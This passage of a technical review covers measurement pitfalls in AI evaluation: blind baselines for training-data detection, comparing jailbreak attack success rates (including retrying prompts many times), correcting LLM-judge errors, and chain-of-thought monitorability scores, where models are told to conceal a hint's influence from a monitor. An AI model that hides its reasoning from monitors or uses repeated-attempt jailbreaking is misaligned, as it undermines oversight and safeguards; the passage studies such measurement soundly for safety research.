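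The published results are still in doubt, because a blind baseline can reveal a flawed dataset without outperforming the detector. If the baseline scores 0.80 without access to the model, a detector's score of 0.88 is no longer good evidence that the detector found traces of training, though it may still work.

### Why later texts cannot give the false-alarm rate

In *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data* (Zhang, Das and colleagues, 2024), the same three researchers and Gautam Kamath extended the argument to lawsuits. An author who accuses a company of using a book needs to show that the detector rarely makes false accusations. For a text x, a model f and a test statistic T that leads to an accusation when it falls in a region S, the false-alarm rate is

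Pr[T(f, x) ∈ S | f did not train on x].

The probability is over different training runs that leave out the book. Outsiders can't estimate it, because they have one finished model and neither the data nor the money to train others. Many studies instead run the detector on other texts outside the model's training data and count how often it flags them.

The two rates can differ greatly. Suppose a model that never trained on the book has a loss of 0 on it in half of all training runs and 1 in the other half, while its loss on every other unseen text is always 1. A detector that flags any loss below 0.5 will wrongly indicate half the time that the company trained on the book, but testing it on the other texts will show no false positives.

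Choosing more similar texts solves only part of the problem. An author could compare a published novel with unpublished drafts, but once the novel is published, other people write about it online. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked her hero's name at random from a list that also contained "Leo Osborne". A model that had never trained on her books would still assign "Harry Potter" a higher probability, because it would have trained on reviews and encyclopaedia articles about him.

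They propose a test that avoids this problem. Before publishing, the author picks a random string from a large set of possible strings and hides it in the text, where only web crawlers are likely to read it. Later, the author ranks all the possible strings by the model's loss. If the model did not train on the text, the hidden string has no reason to rank near the top, and

false-alarm rate ≤ k / N,

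where N is the number of possible strings and the author makes an accusation only if the hidden string is among the k with the lowest loss. With 1,000 strings and k = 10, the rate is at most 1%. The author must plan ahead, so this test is no help with books already online. For those, Zhang and colleagues see more promise in getting the model to reproduce long passages word for word.

### Later datasets and whole-dataset detectors

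The practice continued despite the warning. In December 2025, *FiMMIA* (Emelyanov, Kudriashov and Fenogenova) tested several text and image datasets with simple classifiers that do not use the target model, and some of the AUROCs were close to perfect.

| Dataset | Best published detector | Blind baseline |
|---|---|---|
| WikiMIA-24 | 0.998 | 0.999 |
| VL-MIA-Flickr | 0.942 | 0.991 |
| VL-MIA-DALL-E | 0.840 | 0.999 |
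| VL-MIA-Text, 32 tokens | 0.962 | 0.849 |
| WikiMIA-hard | 0.640 | 0.577 |

The published detectors beat the baseline on the last two datasets. The WikiMIA-hard result is more encouraging because the baseline there is fairly close to chance. On VL-MIA-Text, the detector leads by 0.113, but a stronger blind classifier might close that gap.

On LAION-MI, one baseline missed a flaw that another had found. Emelyanov and colleagues' image classifier identified only 1.11% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, which is about chance, and they describe the dataset as mostly unaffected. Das and colleagues had already identified 8.9% using the captions. A dataset with several kinds of input therefore needs a blind baseline for each.

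A classifier that ignores the model may not be a sufficient baseline for more elaborate detectors. In *Dataset Inference for Data Provenance and Privacy Auditing in Tabular Foundation Models*, Wahdany, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) test whether a whole table was in a model's training set. The models read some labelled rows of a table and predict the labels of others. One of the 20 manipulations gives the model rows with false labels to see whether it still predicts the true ones. They combine the model's responses into a fingerprint of 678 numbers and compare it with the fingerprints of tables known not to be in the training set. The AUROC reached 0.99 for one model.

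A fingerprint depends on the table as well as the model's training. Some tables may have unusual fingerprints because they are easy for any competent model to predict. Wahdany and colleagues keep a feature only if it separates the suspect tables from the known non-members better than it separates two random halves of the non-members. This removes noisy features, but it would keep features that reflect a consistent difference between the two kinds of table themselves.

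The second model that Ashuach and colleagues used as a control can serve as the blind baseline here if it was trained on none of the tables. If its fingerprints identified the "members" with an AUROC of 0.95, most of the original 0.99 would reflect the tables themselves. The two models should be similar in design and ability, since a weak second model would make the first model's result look better than it is.

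### Reporting the gain or rebuilding the data

Researchers should report how much a detector improves on a blind baseline whenever one exists. Whether they also need new data depends partly on whether the shortcut would work in real use. If a chatbot's longer answers really are wrong more often, a monitor can legitimately use length, and the gain over length shows how much a more resource-intensive detector adds. But a text's date wouldn't help an author who suspects that a company trained on an old book, because the company could have left that book out.

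For training-data detectors, a blind baseline that scores well above chance is a reason to rebuild the dataset. Small deviations from chance are inevitable, and with 500 members and 500 non-members, a useless baseline will usually score between about 0.46 and 0.54. A baseline score of 0.80, however, means the dataset is seriously flawed. Subtracting that score from the detector's does not fix the flaw, because the detector may be using the same shortcut more effectively.

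The safest remedy is to split the data at random before training. Das and colleagues recommend testing detectors on models trained on the Pile, a text collection with an official test set, or on random samples from the larger DataComp and DataComp-LM collections. If the developers filtered the training sample for quality, researchers must apply the same filter to the non-members, or the filter will create a new shortcut. A random split allows a fair comparison of detectors on that model, but it does not measure their false-alarm rate on a commercial model with secret training data, so the best detector in the comparison could still be unreliable in court.

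## Attack success rates and monitorability scores

Invalid labels can also distort red-teaming results. The usual score is the attack success rate, the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a model to comply. Researchers compare these rates to claim that one model is safer, or one attack more effective, than another. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that these comparisons often don't support such claims, because the rates measure different quantities or measure the right quantity badly.

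### What two success rates must have in common

Chouldechova and colleagues begin with a clinical trial in which 65% of patients survive on a new treatment and 40% on the old one. These figures estimate what doctors want to know, the survival rate among all patients who might take each treatment. Statisticians call that rate the estimand. If the trial compared two-year survival on the new treatment with three-year survival on the old one, adding patients would not make the comparison fair, because the estimands differ.

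For a single attempt per request, the estimand behind an attack success rate is

α = Pr[s(response, request) = 1],

where the request comes at random from some population and s is the true criterion for success, such as an expert's ruling that the response breaks a stated policy. In practice, researchers use a list of prompts in place of the population and a judge in place of s. The judge may be a person, a keyword program or a language model. Comparing two rates then requires four things:

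1. Both rates have the same target quantity, so success means the same thing and the attackers have the same access and resources.
2. The prompts represent the same population of requests.
3. The same rule turns several attempts at a request into one success or failure.
4. The judge's labels are valid for both.

Following the same procedure twice does not guarantee a fair comparison. An unchanged benchmark stops being a fair test once one of the models has trained on it. An identical procedure is also not always necessary, since a test for toxic speech in Canada needs different materials in English and French.

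Attack success rates are hard to compare across kinds of risk because the prompt sets may differ in difficulty. A model might comply with 60% of the prompts about adult content and 20% of those about crime just because the first set is easier. The comparison would make sense if both sets were samples of real user requests.

Some prompts are not harmful. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 prompts that were supposed to violate providers' usage policies, and models complied with 31% to 52% of them without any attack. One asks for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues checked the ten prompts about political activities against OpenAI's policy. They judged that complying would clearly violate the policy for one prompt, clearly not violate it for two, and be borderline for seven. Many of the prompts ask whether the model can do something rather than asking it to do so. The policy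 check is one team's reading of one category out of 16, so it does not show how many of the 160 prompts are flawed.

### Counting any success in many attempts

If each attempt succeeds with probability p and attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^K.

An attack with a 2% chance of success per attempt has a 64% chance of succeeding at least once in 50 independent attempts. The 64% figure is relevant when an attacker can retry freely, but comparing it with another method's one-attempt rate would be a mistake.

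Chouldechova and colleagues found this mistake in a published comparison of two jailbreak methods, where the new method scored 89% and the established one 31%. The new method produced 392 responses to each request, and the judge marked only the one that a scoring model picked as most promising. The established method produced a single response. With 392 attempts, even a 1% chance per attempt gives a 98% chance of at least one success, so the two rates cannot show which method is better. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest giving the established method 392 attempts as well, using candidates it already generates. That would equalise the number of attempts but not necessarily the computation.

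The 64% figure also depends on the assumption that every request has the same 2% chance. The table shows how the figure changes when the chance varies between requests but still averages 2%.

| Chance of success per attempt | One attempt | Any of 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 2% for every request | 2% | 64% |
| 4% for half the requests, 0% for the rest | 2% | 44% |
| 100% for 2 requests in 100, 0% for the rest | 2% | 2% |

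Converting a one-attempt average into an any-of-50 rate requires the results for each request. When Chouldechova and colleagues increased the randomness of Llama 2 13B Chat's answers, the one-attempt rate stayed near 20% except at the highest settings, but the any-of-49 rate rose. More randomness lowered the chance of success for many requests but raised it slightly above zero for others, and a small chance is enough when there are 49 attempts. The one-attempt rate rose more clearly in the smaller 7B model.

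Repeated attempts with unmodified prompts also make a strong baseline. Chu and colleagues tested 17 jailbreak methods, counting a success if any of about 50 attempts worked, but gave the unmodified prompts only one attempt. When Chouldechova and colleagues gave the unmodified prompts 50 attempts on Llama 2 7B Chat, the success rate was 83%. In Chu and colleagues' study, the best jailbreak reached 88% on that model, and most were below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the comparison is only approximate.

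The name "Top-1" can be misleading because papers use it for two different measures. Some use it for the share of requests on which at least one prompt template works, and others for the success rate of the single best template. With four requests, if one template works only on requests 1 and 2 and another only on requests 3 and 4, the first definition gives 100% and the second gives 50%.

### How judge errors change the rate

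Let TPR be the judge's detection rate for real successes, also called its sensitivity, and FPR its false-alarm rate, or false-positive rate. For single attempts, the expected success rate is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α).

Suppose the true attack success rate is 10%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and a 2% false positive rate would give a measured rate of 0.090 + 0.018, or 10.8%. A judge with 95% sensitivity and a 15% false positive rate would give 0.095 + 0.135, or 23%. The second judge detects more of the real successes, but its measured rate is more than double the true rate because 90% of the responses are failures and it counts 15% of them as successes.

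A comparison of two systems can be biased even when the same judge scores both, if the judge's error rates differ between them. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both systems have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, but it reports 46% for system A and 60% for system B. These figures imply that the judge has a sensitivity of 76% and a false-positive rate of 16% on A, compared with 90% and 30% on B.

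There is evidence that real judges behave this way. Andriushchenko and colleagues reported that their judges often mistook one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours for a harmful response, but rarely made this error on other models. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the choice of judge also reversed a ranking in those results.

| Judge | Claude Haiku | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | 24% | 40% |
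| ChatGPT | 64% | 36% |

Repeated attempts greatly increase the effect of false positives. If a model never complies but the judge wrongly flags 2% of its responses, and these errors are independent, the any-of-50 rate is again 64%. Some of the 83% for unmodified prompts could therefore be judge error, especially since very random answers may be hard to judge. The experiment was about aggregation and took the judge's verdicts as correct.

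### Correcting for judge error

Researchers can estimate the judge's errors by having people label a sample of responses, then solve the formula above for the true rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend this correction, which Rogan and Gladen published in 1978 for medical tests:

corrected rate = (reported rate − FPR) / (TPR − FPR).

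For the second judge, this gives (0.23 − 0.15) / (0.95 − 0.15) = 0.10, the true rate. The denominator, called Youden's J, is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth.

The correction has a cost in precision. With n judged responses and a human-labelled sample of m₁ successes and m₀ failures, the variance of the corrected rate θ is approximately

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² FPR(1 − FPR)/m₀ + θ² TPR(1 − TPR)/m₁] / J²,

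where p is the reported rate. The table applies this to 1,000 judged responses and a separate random sample of 200 human labels, which would contain about 20 successes and 180 failures.

| Method | Reported rate | Corrected rate | Standard error, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge with TPR 90%, FPR 2% | 10.8% | 10% | 1.7 |
| Judge with TPR 95%, FPR 15% | 23% | 10% | 3.5 |
| Human labels alone | 10% | – | 2.1 |

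Using the first judge gives a more precise estimate than the human labels alone. Using the second gives a less precise one, so the team would do better to ignore its 1,000 verdicts and report the human sample. Precision also depends on how the human labels are divided between successes and failures. With 100 of each, the standard error for the second judge would rise to 4.4 points, because most of the uncertainty comes from its false-positive rate. Lee, Zeng and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first and using it to decide how many of each kind to collect.

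### When the correction fails

A J close to zero makes the correction unstable, because dividing by a small number magnifies every error. A small sample can also produce impossible results. If the judge's uncorrected rate is 12% and its false-positive rate, estimated from the human labels, is 15%, the corrected rate is negative. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses the same estimator and assumes that the labelled sample is independent of the test sample.

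Correcting two models' results with the same error rates can be worse than not correcting them at all. The table applies system A's error rates to both systems in Chouldechova and colleagues' example.

| | System A | System B | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rate | 50% | 50% | 0 |
| Judge's report | 46% | 60% | 14 |
| Both corrected with A's error rates | 50% | 73% | 23 |
| Each corrected with its own error rates | 50% | 50% | 0 |

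The shared correction divides the false gap by J, which is 0.6 here, so the gap grows. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows that this can happen with real judges. Two judges graded the answers of Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B to questions from MMLU-Pro, a multi-subject benchmark with known answers. The table gives each judge's J.

| Subject | Judge | J on Gemma's answers | J on Qwen's answers |
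|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | 0.40 | 0.52 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | 0.64 | 0.67 |
| Biology | Mistral Large | 0.09 | 0.38 |
| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | 0.18 | 0.53 |

In biology, both judges were much worse at marking Gemma's answers than Qwen's. One comparison that used shared error rates got the sign of the difference wrong, and its confidence interval excluded the true value. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model before sharing error rates between them. If the confidence interval for the difference in J includes zero, sharing may be acceptable, but a small sample would often produce such an interval even when the judge's errors differ between models.

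An alternative, PPI++, starts from the average of the human labels and adjusts it by the difference between the judge's average verdicts on the test and labelled samples. It gives a poor judge less weight, so it performed better in Fiedler's simulations, but it needs labelled responses from each model. Lee, Zeng and colleagues find that such methods can be biased when the labelled sample differs from the test data, whereas the Rogan–Gladen correction stays valid if the judge's error rates don't change.

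That assumption often goes untested. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used GPT-5.4 to judge whether pairs of points from different reviewers were similar. It then corrected the verdicts on 65,704 pairs using error rates from 164 labelled pairs. None of the 164 compared two human reviewers, so the paper had to assume that the error rates were the same for those pairs. Error rates can also go out of date. *JudgeArena* (Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues, 2026) points out that companies silently update or retire the closed models that many benchmarks use as judges.

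When an attack counts as successful if any of 50 attempts succeeds, evaluators have to check that overall verdict against human labels. Error rates for single responses don't account for the false positives that accumulate over attempts.

### Two scores for monitorability

Similar problems affect monitorability scores, which measure how well a monitor can infer something about a model's behaviour from its written reasoning. Ivanova and colleagues use their chain-of-thought tasks to compare monitoring methods, but researchers use monitorability scores mainly to compare models.

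A common test adds a hint to a question, as in Oldfield and colleagues' experiments, and asks whether the reasoning reveals its influence. Let p₁ be the share of runs that end in the hinted answer when the hint is present, and p₀ the share that end in the same answer without it. If p₁ is larger,

R = (p₁ − p₀) / p₁

is the smallest share of the hinted answers that the hint can have caused. Suppose p₁ is 0.8 and p₀ is 0.2. Then R is 0.75, so at least three-quarters of the hinted answers depend on the hint.

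Let f be the share of hinted answers that the monitor flags as influenced. The MonitorBench score, as Wang, Balappanawar and Zhang (2026), in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models*, define it for these tests, is

min(1, f / R).

Guan and colleagues' g-mean², from *Monitoring Monitorability*, adds a penalty for false alarms. In the form given by Fu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Be Monitored*, it is

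min(1, f / R) × √(TNR₁ × TNR₀).

TNR₁ is the share of runs the monitor leaves unflagged when the hint is present but the model gives a different answer. TNR₀ is the share it leaves unflagged when there is no hint. The table applies both formulas to four invented monitors, with R at 0.75.

| Monitor | MonitorBench score | g-mean² |
|---|---|---|
| Flags 60% of hinted answers, 10% of other answers with the hint present, and 5% of runs without a hint | 0.80 | 0.74 |
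| Flags every run | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Flags 75% of all runs at random | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| Flags every answer that matches a hint | 1.00 | 1.00 |

A monitor that flags everything gets the maximum score under the MonitorBench formula and zero under g-mean². The monitor used for published MonitorBench scores, however, is usually a language model instructed to flag a run only if the reasoning explicitly relies on the hint. Wang and colleagues compared three such models on one task, which all agreed in over 90% of cases. But monitors can also agree on false alarms, so researchers who use this formula should separately report how often the monitor flags runs without a hint.

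The last row shows a weakness in both scores. The monitor in that row ignores the reasoning and flags every hinted answer, including those the model would have given anyway. Its g-mean² is still perfect because neither TNR₁ nor TNR₀ covers those answers. *The First Few Tokens Matter* (2026) hides the final answer from the monitor, which makes this shortcut harder, although the reasoning may still state the answer.

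### Disagreements about false alarms

In *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026) deliberately leave out the false-alarm term. A hint can influence a model's reasoning even if the model doesn't give the hinted answer, and TNR₁ would penalize a monitor for correctly reporting this influence.

Their choice is reasonable for the claim they make. They found that a patient's sex influenced at least 19% of a model's correct diagnoses on a difficult medical task, even when the model needed its written reasoning to reach them, yet the reasoning almost never mentioned this influence. False alarms could only have raised the score, so they cannot explain why it was low. A high score would be much weaker evidence that a model is easy to monitor, because false alarms could have raised it. TNR₀ avoids their objection because an absent hint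 cannot have influenced anything.

Papers also use the name g-mean² for different formulas. *Monitorability as a Free Gift* (Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju, 2026) describes it as the product of sensitivity and specificity, the share of negatives left unflagged. Fu and colleagues drop TNR₀ from their version because it hardly varied in their tests. For the first monitor in the table, their version gives 0.72 instead of 0.74. The difference would be large for a monitor that often flags runs without a hint.

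### What a high score can hide

Dividing by R gives the monitor the benefit of the doubt. Suppose 100 runs end in the hinted answer, the hint caused 75 of them, and the monitor flags 60. If all 60 flags fall on those 75 runs, the monitor catches 80% of the answers the hint caused. But if 25 flags fall on answers the model would have given anyway, only 35 remain for the other 75, and the monitor catches 47%. Fu and colleagues prove that the true detection rate lies between

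max(0, (f + R − 1) / R) and min(1, f / R).

Both scores use the upper limit as their sensitivity term. Using the lower limit instead can affect conclusions about training. After Fu and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-4B to describe how hints affected it, the model's score on one set of logic questions rose by 12.45 points with the upper limit but fell by 6.22 points with the lower one.

The limits also show why models that respond differently to hints are hard to compare. Suppose a monitor flags 30% of hinted answers from each of two models, but R is 0.75 for the first and 0.25 for the second. The first model scores 0.40 and the second scores 1.00. The second model's perfect score reflects a weak hint and is almost no evidence about its reasoning, because the true detection rate could be anywhere from 0 to 1.

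Chance can also distort the score, because researchers usually keep only questions on which the hint seems to have an effect. Wang and colleagues ran each question four times and kept those with any positive effect. If a model gives the hinted answer half the time with or without the hint, four runs in each condition would show a positive effect 36% of the time. The true R for such a question is zero, but a monitor that correctly flags nothing gets a score of zero.

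Bürger and colleagues require an estimated effect above 8 percentage points. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) follows Guan and colleagues in using one set of responses to choose the questions and another to compute the score. This avoids inflating the score with questions on which chance exaggerated the effect. For the same reason, researchers should not report a probe's validation score as its final result.

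### Whether the score belongs to the model or the monitor

Xiong and colleagues treat monitorability as a property of the model, independent of the monitor's ability, while Fu and colleagues say it depends on both. The formulas support Fu and colleagues, since f, TNR₁ and TNR₀ all come from a particular monitor's verdicts. A weak monitor may miss clear evidence in a model's reasoning, so a low score alone cannot show whether the model or the monitor is the cause.

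To compare models, researchers need to keep the monitor, its instructions, what it can see, the hints and the questions the same. Wang and colleagues, for example, tested models that pass each token through the same layers several times, and changed only the number of passes. They used the same monitor throughout and scored only questions on which the hint helped at every setting. One small model, when told to conceal the hint's influence, scored 77.9% on logic puzzles with four passes and 41.8% with eight. Its reasoning did not become systematically shorter, so length probably doesn't explain the drop. Five of the eight tasks showed no such decline.

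Reasoning length is harder to control between different models. *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026) found that a text-diffusion model was about as monitorable as the corresponding Gemma model, although it wrote less reasoning. Longer reasoning is generally easier to monitor, so the diffusion model might have scored higher at equal length. A researcher studying the effect of the architecture should try to match length, but a developer choosing between the two models should compare them without matching length, because the monitor would have to work with the shorter reasoning in practice.

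Comparing monitors instead requires every monitor to read the same saved reasoning from the same model. R is then identical for all of them, but capping sensitivity at 1 can hide differences between them. If R is 0.75, a monitor that flags 75% of hinted answers and one that flags 95% both get the maximum sensitivity score. Reporting f and the false-alarm rates would show the difference.

A developer may instead want to choose a model and monitor together. Both can then vary while the tasks, false-alarm rate and budget stay fixed. Testing every monitor on every model's reasoning (a crossed design) would show whether one model is easier to monitor in general or only with a particular monitor.

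## Statistical tests for comparing methods

A difference between two scores can be due to chance even when the labels are valid and the conditions match. How much chance matters depends on what the scores are meant to estimate. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026, NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities a score can estimate. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on the exact questions in the benchmark. Generalised accuracy is its expected score on all questions of that kind, of which the benchmark is a sample.

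Suppose a model always gives the same answers to 198 questions and gets 75% right. Its benchmark accuracy is exactly 75%, because repeating the test would change nothing, but its generalised accuracy is uncertain, because another 198 questions might have been easier or harder. The usual standard error is √(0.75 × 0.25 / 198), or 3.1 points. The resulting 95% confidence interval of about 69% to 81% is reasonable for generalised accuracy but far too wide for benchmark accuracy.

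### Simple averages and mixed models

Keller and colleagues tested 22 frontier models on GPQA-Diamond, BIG-Bench Hard (a collection of reasoning tasks) and the multilingual Global-MMLU Lite. They calculated intervals in three ways. The first uses a simple average and divides the standard deviation of the results by the square root of the number of questions. The second, a "regression-free" method, also averages scores but uses several answers to each question. The third, a generalised linear mixed model (GLMM), estimates each question's difficulty and each model's ability. NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, compares the intervals on GPQA-Diamond.

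| Method | Benchmark accuracy | Generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Too wide | Valid, but the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid and much narrower | Valid and narrower |
| GLMM | – | Narrowest, under extra assumptions |

The estimates were similar, so the choice of method mainly affects which differences count as significant. Some pairs of models differed significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. For those pairs, one model is better on the benchmark's questions, but there is not enough evidence that it would be better on new ones.

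A simple GLMM for model m and question i is

log[p / (1 − p)] = θ_m + u_i, where u_i ~ Normal(0, σ²).

Here p is the probability of a correct answer, θ_m is the model's ability, and u_i is higher for easier questions. If θ_m is 1.39 and σ is 2, the model has an 80% chance of answering an average question correctly, 35% for one that is two units harder and 97% for one that is two units easier. Its generalised accuracy, the average of p over the distribution of questions, is about 70%.

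The extra precision of this version depends on assuming that question difficulties are independent and normally distributed, and that all models find the same questions hard. If one model struggles with certain questions that other models find easier, its repeated answers to each of those questions will tend to be wrong together. The formula counts them as independent evidence, so the interval will be too narrow. Hardy, Azam and colleagues (2026), in *Agent Evaluation Reliability*, add a term for each combination of model and task to allow for this. They also warn against treating right-or-wrong results as normally distributed, which is especially misleading for scores near 0% or 100%.

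Leaving out a term can also make an interval too wide. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) compared six small language models on 1,497 questions. Its first mixed model included a term for each question's subject but not for the question itself, and gave a standard error of 1.57 points for the gap between two of the language models. Adding the question term reduced the standard error to 1.30. NIST claims better precision for GLMMs only when they are well specified, and notes that they provide some ways to check their assumptions.

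### Two monitors on the same 300 items

When two methods run on the same items, a paired comparison can detect smaller differences than an unpaired one because both methods are tested on the same easy and hard cases. For example, if monitor A classifies 80% of 300 items correctly and monitor B 84%, an unpaired test would not find the difference significant at the 5% level, but a paired test may.

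| | B correct | B wrong |
|---|---|---|
| A correct | 230 | 10 |
| A wrong | 22 | 38 |

If the monitors had run on separate sets of items, the standard error of the gap would be

√[(0.80 × 0.20 + 0.84 × 0.16) / 300] = 3.1 points,

so the 4-point gap would be 1.3 standard errors. But they disagree on only 32 items, and the paired standard error is

√[(32/300 − 0.04²) / 300] = 1.9 points.

The gap is now 2.1 standard errors, with a 95% interval of 0.3 to 7.7 points. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends pairing wherever possible, because it reduces the standard error without extra data whenever two models tend to get the same questions wrong.

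McNemar's test compares two monitors using only the cases where they disagree. If the monitors were equally accurate, each disagreement would be equally likely to favour either one. The exact version of the test calculates the chance, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the one observed. *MameLoshnLM* (2026) uses this version to compare a Yiddish language model with Llama. Two approximations are also common.

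| Version | Calculation | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Without correction | (22 − 10)² / 32 = 4.50 | 0.034 |
| With continuity correction | (12 − 1)² / 32 = 3.78 | 0.052 |
| Exact | 22 or more of 32 tosses, in either direction | 0.0501 |

Only the uncorrected version falls below the usual threshold of 0.05. *Evaluating Ukrainian Grammatical Competence in Language Models* (2026) uses the correction throughout. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing evaluations, uses the exact test when there are fewer than 25 disagreements and the correction otherwise. Researchers should choose which version to use before seeing the results, and shouldn't treat 0.034 and 0.052 as very different strengths of evidence when both come from the same data.

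A single wrong label would matter more than the choice of version. If one of the 22 items were mislabeled, the split would become 21 to 11 and the exact p-value would rise to 0.11. *Decision and System One models in rheumatology* (2026) also warns that a significant result can rest on a handful of questions.

### Which repetitions reveal which variation

The paired test treats each item's result as given, but a language model may answer differently next time. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, splits the variance of the difference between models A and B into two parts:

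Var(A − B) = Var_items[average difference on an item] + Average_items[variance between answers to the same item].

Different repetitions are needed to measure each part, and training adds a third source of variation.

| Source | Repetition that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Items | Test the same models on new items, or estimate the effect from differences between existing items |
| Sampled outputs | Have the same models answer the same items again |
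| Training seeds | Retrain the models with new seeds and test them on the same items |

Running a fixed test ten times does not measure how much the results depend on the choice of items. Wang criticises the paper that introduced Terminal-Bench because its confidence intervals reflect only variation between runs.

Averaging several answers to each question can make a paired test much more sensitive. Wang gives approximate figures for HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, when models score around 50%.

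| Comparison | Smallest significant gap, in points |
|---|---|
| Unpaired, one answer per problem | 11 |
| Unpaired, averaged answers | 8 |
| Paired, one answer per problem | 8 |
| Paired, averaged answers | 2–4 |

Pairing and averaging work well together because they reduce different parts of the variance. In most of Wang's paired comparisons, sampled outputs contributed more variance than items did. The data came only from tests of answer correctness, so results for monitors may differ. A trained probe always gives the same score for the same activations, so when comparing a probe with a language-model monitor, only the language-model monitor might benefit from repeated verdicts.

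Lowering the temperature is a poor substitute for averaging several answers to each question. In an example from Miller, a model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model gets each question either always right or always wrong. This triples the variance between questions from 1/12 to 1/4, and averaging repeated answers cannot reduce it.

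Repeated answers also show whether failures are predictable. This matters because users can avoid giving an agent tasks it always fails, but they can't avoid random failures this way. In NIST's data, models averaged about 83% on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about tables of penguins and one about logical fallacies. Models were more consistent when repeating the same penguin question than the same fallacy question, but their performance varied more between penguin questions. *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), by researchers at Princeton University, recommends running agents several times per task, and the researchers used five runs.

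Training seeds need separate treatment because one seed can change the answers to many questions at once. Wang tested pairs of models that differed only in their training seed. More pairs differed significantly than chance would predict on the NQ benchmark, and fewer did on HellaSwag. A significant difference between two trained models therefore does not show that one training method is better. Researchers who claim that one method is better need several training runs per method and should treat the run as the unit of comparison.

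Extra items do not reduce variation between scaffolds either. Hardy and colleagues define the reliability of a model ranking as

σ²_M / [σ²_M + σ²_IM/n_i + σ²_MA/n_a + σ²_e/(n_i n_a)],

where n_i is the number of tasks and n_a the number of scaffolds. The variances describe lasting differences between models (M), differences in how models respond to particular tasks (IM) or scaffolds (MA), and everything else (e). With unlimited tasks, the second and fourth terms in the denominator disappear, but σ²_MA/n_a remains. If σ²_M is 1 and σ²_MA is 0.5, two scaffolds limit reliability to 0.80, and five raise the limit to 0.91.

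Across 22 agent benchmarks, reliability was 0.935 to 0.994 for ranking fixed combinations of model and scaffold, but only 0.148 to 0.841 for ranking the models themselves. Even with unlimited tasks, reliability for ranking the models would have risen by at most 0.097. The same reasoning applies to the scoring and prompt settings that reversed rankings in *SafetyRepro*.

### Related items

Most of these formulas assume that items are independent. This assumption fails when a benchmark includes several questions about one passage or versions of each question in several languages. A model that misinterprets a passage may get every question about it wrong, so ten questions about one passage provide less information than ten unrelated ones.

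For differences d between two methods, Miller's clustered standard error is

(1/n) × √{Σ_clusters [Σ_items in cluster (d − average d)]²}.

Deviations in the same direction add up within a cluster before they are squared, which makes the standard error larger. Miller also calculated clustered standard errors for the scores of individual Anthropic models. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the clustered error was 3.05 times the ordinary one, so the test was about as precise as one with 1,030 independent questions. The ratio was 1.88 on a mathematics test with 250 problems, each in ten languages, and 1.10 on another reading test, RACE-H.

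The same problem affects monitors when several test items come from one conversation. If the 32 disagreements in the earlier example came from only ten conversations, McNemar's test would probably give too small a p-value. Researchers can use the clustered formula or resample whole conversations instead of single items. A mixed model can also account for clusters, but Mandujano Reyes found that when right-or-wrong data were only weakly clustered, the model could estimate the clustering as zero and so fail to correct for it.

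### How many items a comparison needs

Power is the probability that a test will detect a difference of a given size. Miller's formula for the number of independent items is

n = (z_{α/2} + z_β)² × (ω² + σ²_A/K_A + σ²_B/K_B) / δ².

Here δ is the gap to detect, and ω² is the variance across items of the average difference between the two models. σ²_A and σ²_B are the variances between each model's repeated answers to the same item, and K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers each model gives per item. For 80% power at the 5% significance level, the first bracket is 1.96 + 0.84. With ω² = 1/9 and no variation between repeated answers, detecting a 3-point gap takes about 969 items.

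Miller also considers a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA-Diamond. Under plausible assumptions, sampling ten answers per question instead of one reduces the smallest detectable gap from about 13 points to 7.5. Unlimited answers would reduce it only to 6.6, because the variation between questions would remain.

For the two monitors, the total variance per item is about 0.105. If the true gap is 4 points, a test on 300 items has only 57% power, and the team would need about 515 items to reach 80%. Without pairing, it would need about 1,440 items for each monitor.

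Low power also makes significant results misleading. With 300 items, the observed gap must be at least 3.7 points to be significant. If the true gap were 2 points, every significant result in the right direction would overstate it by at least 1.7 points. A non-significant result from such a small test is weak evidence that two monitors are equally good.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Four models can be compared in six pairs. If all four are equally good and each test has a 5% false-positive rate, six independent tests would produce at least one false positive 26% of the time. The tests are not independent because they share models. In a simulation by Mandujano Reyes, the rate of at least one false positive was 19.2%, and correcting for multiple comparisons lowered it to 4.2%.

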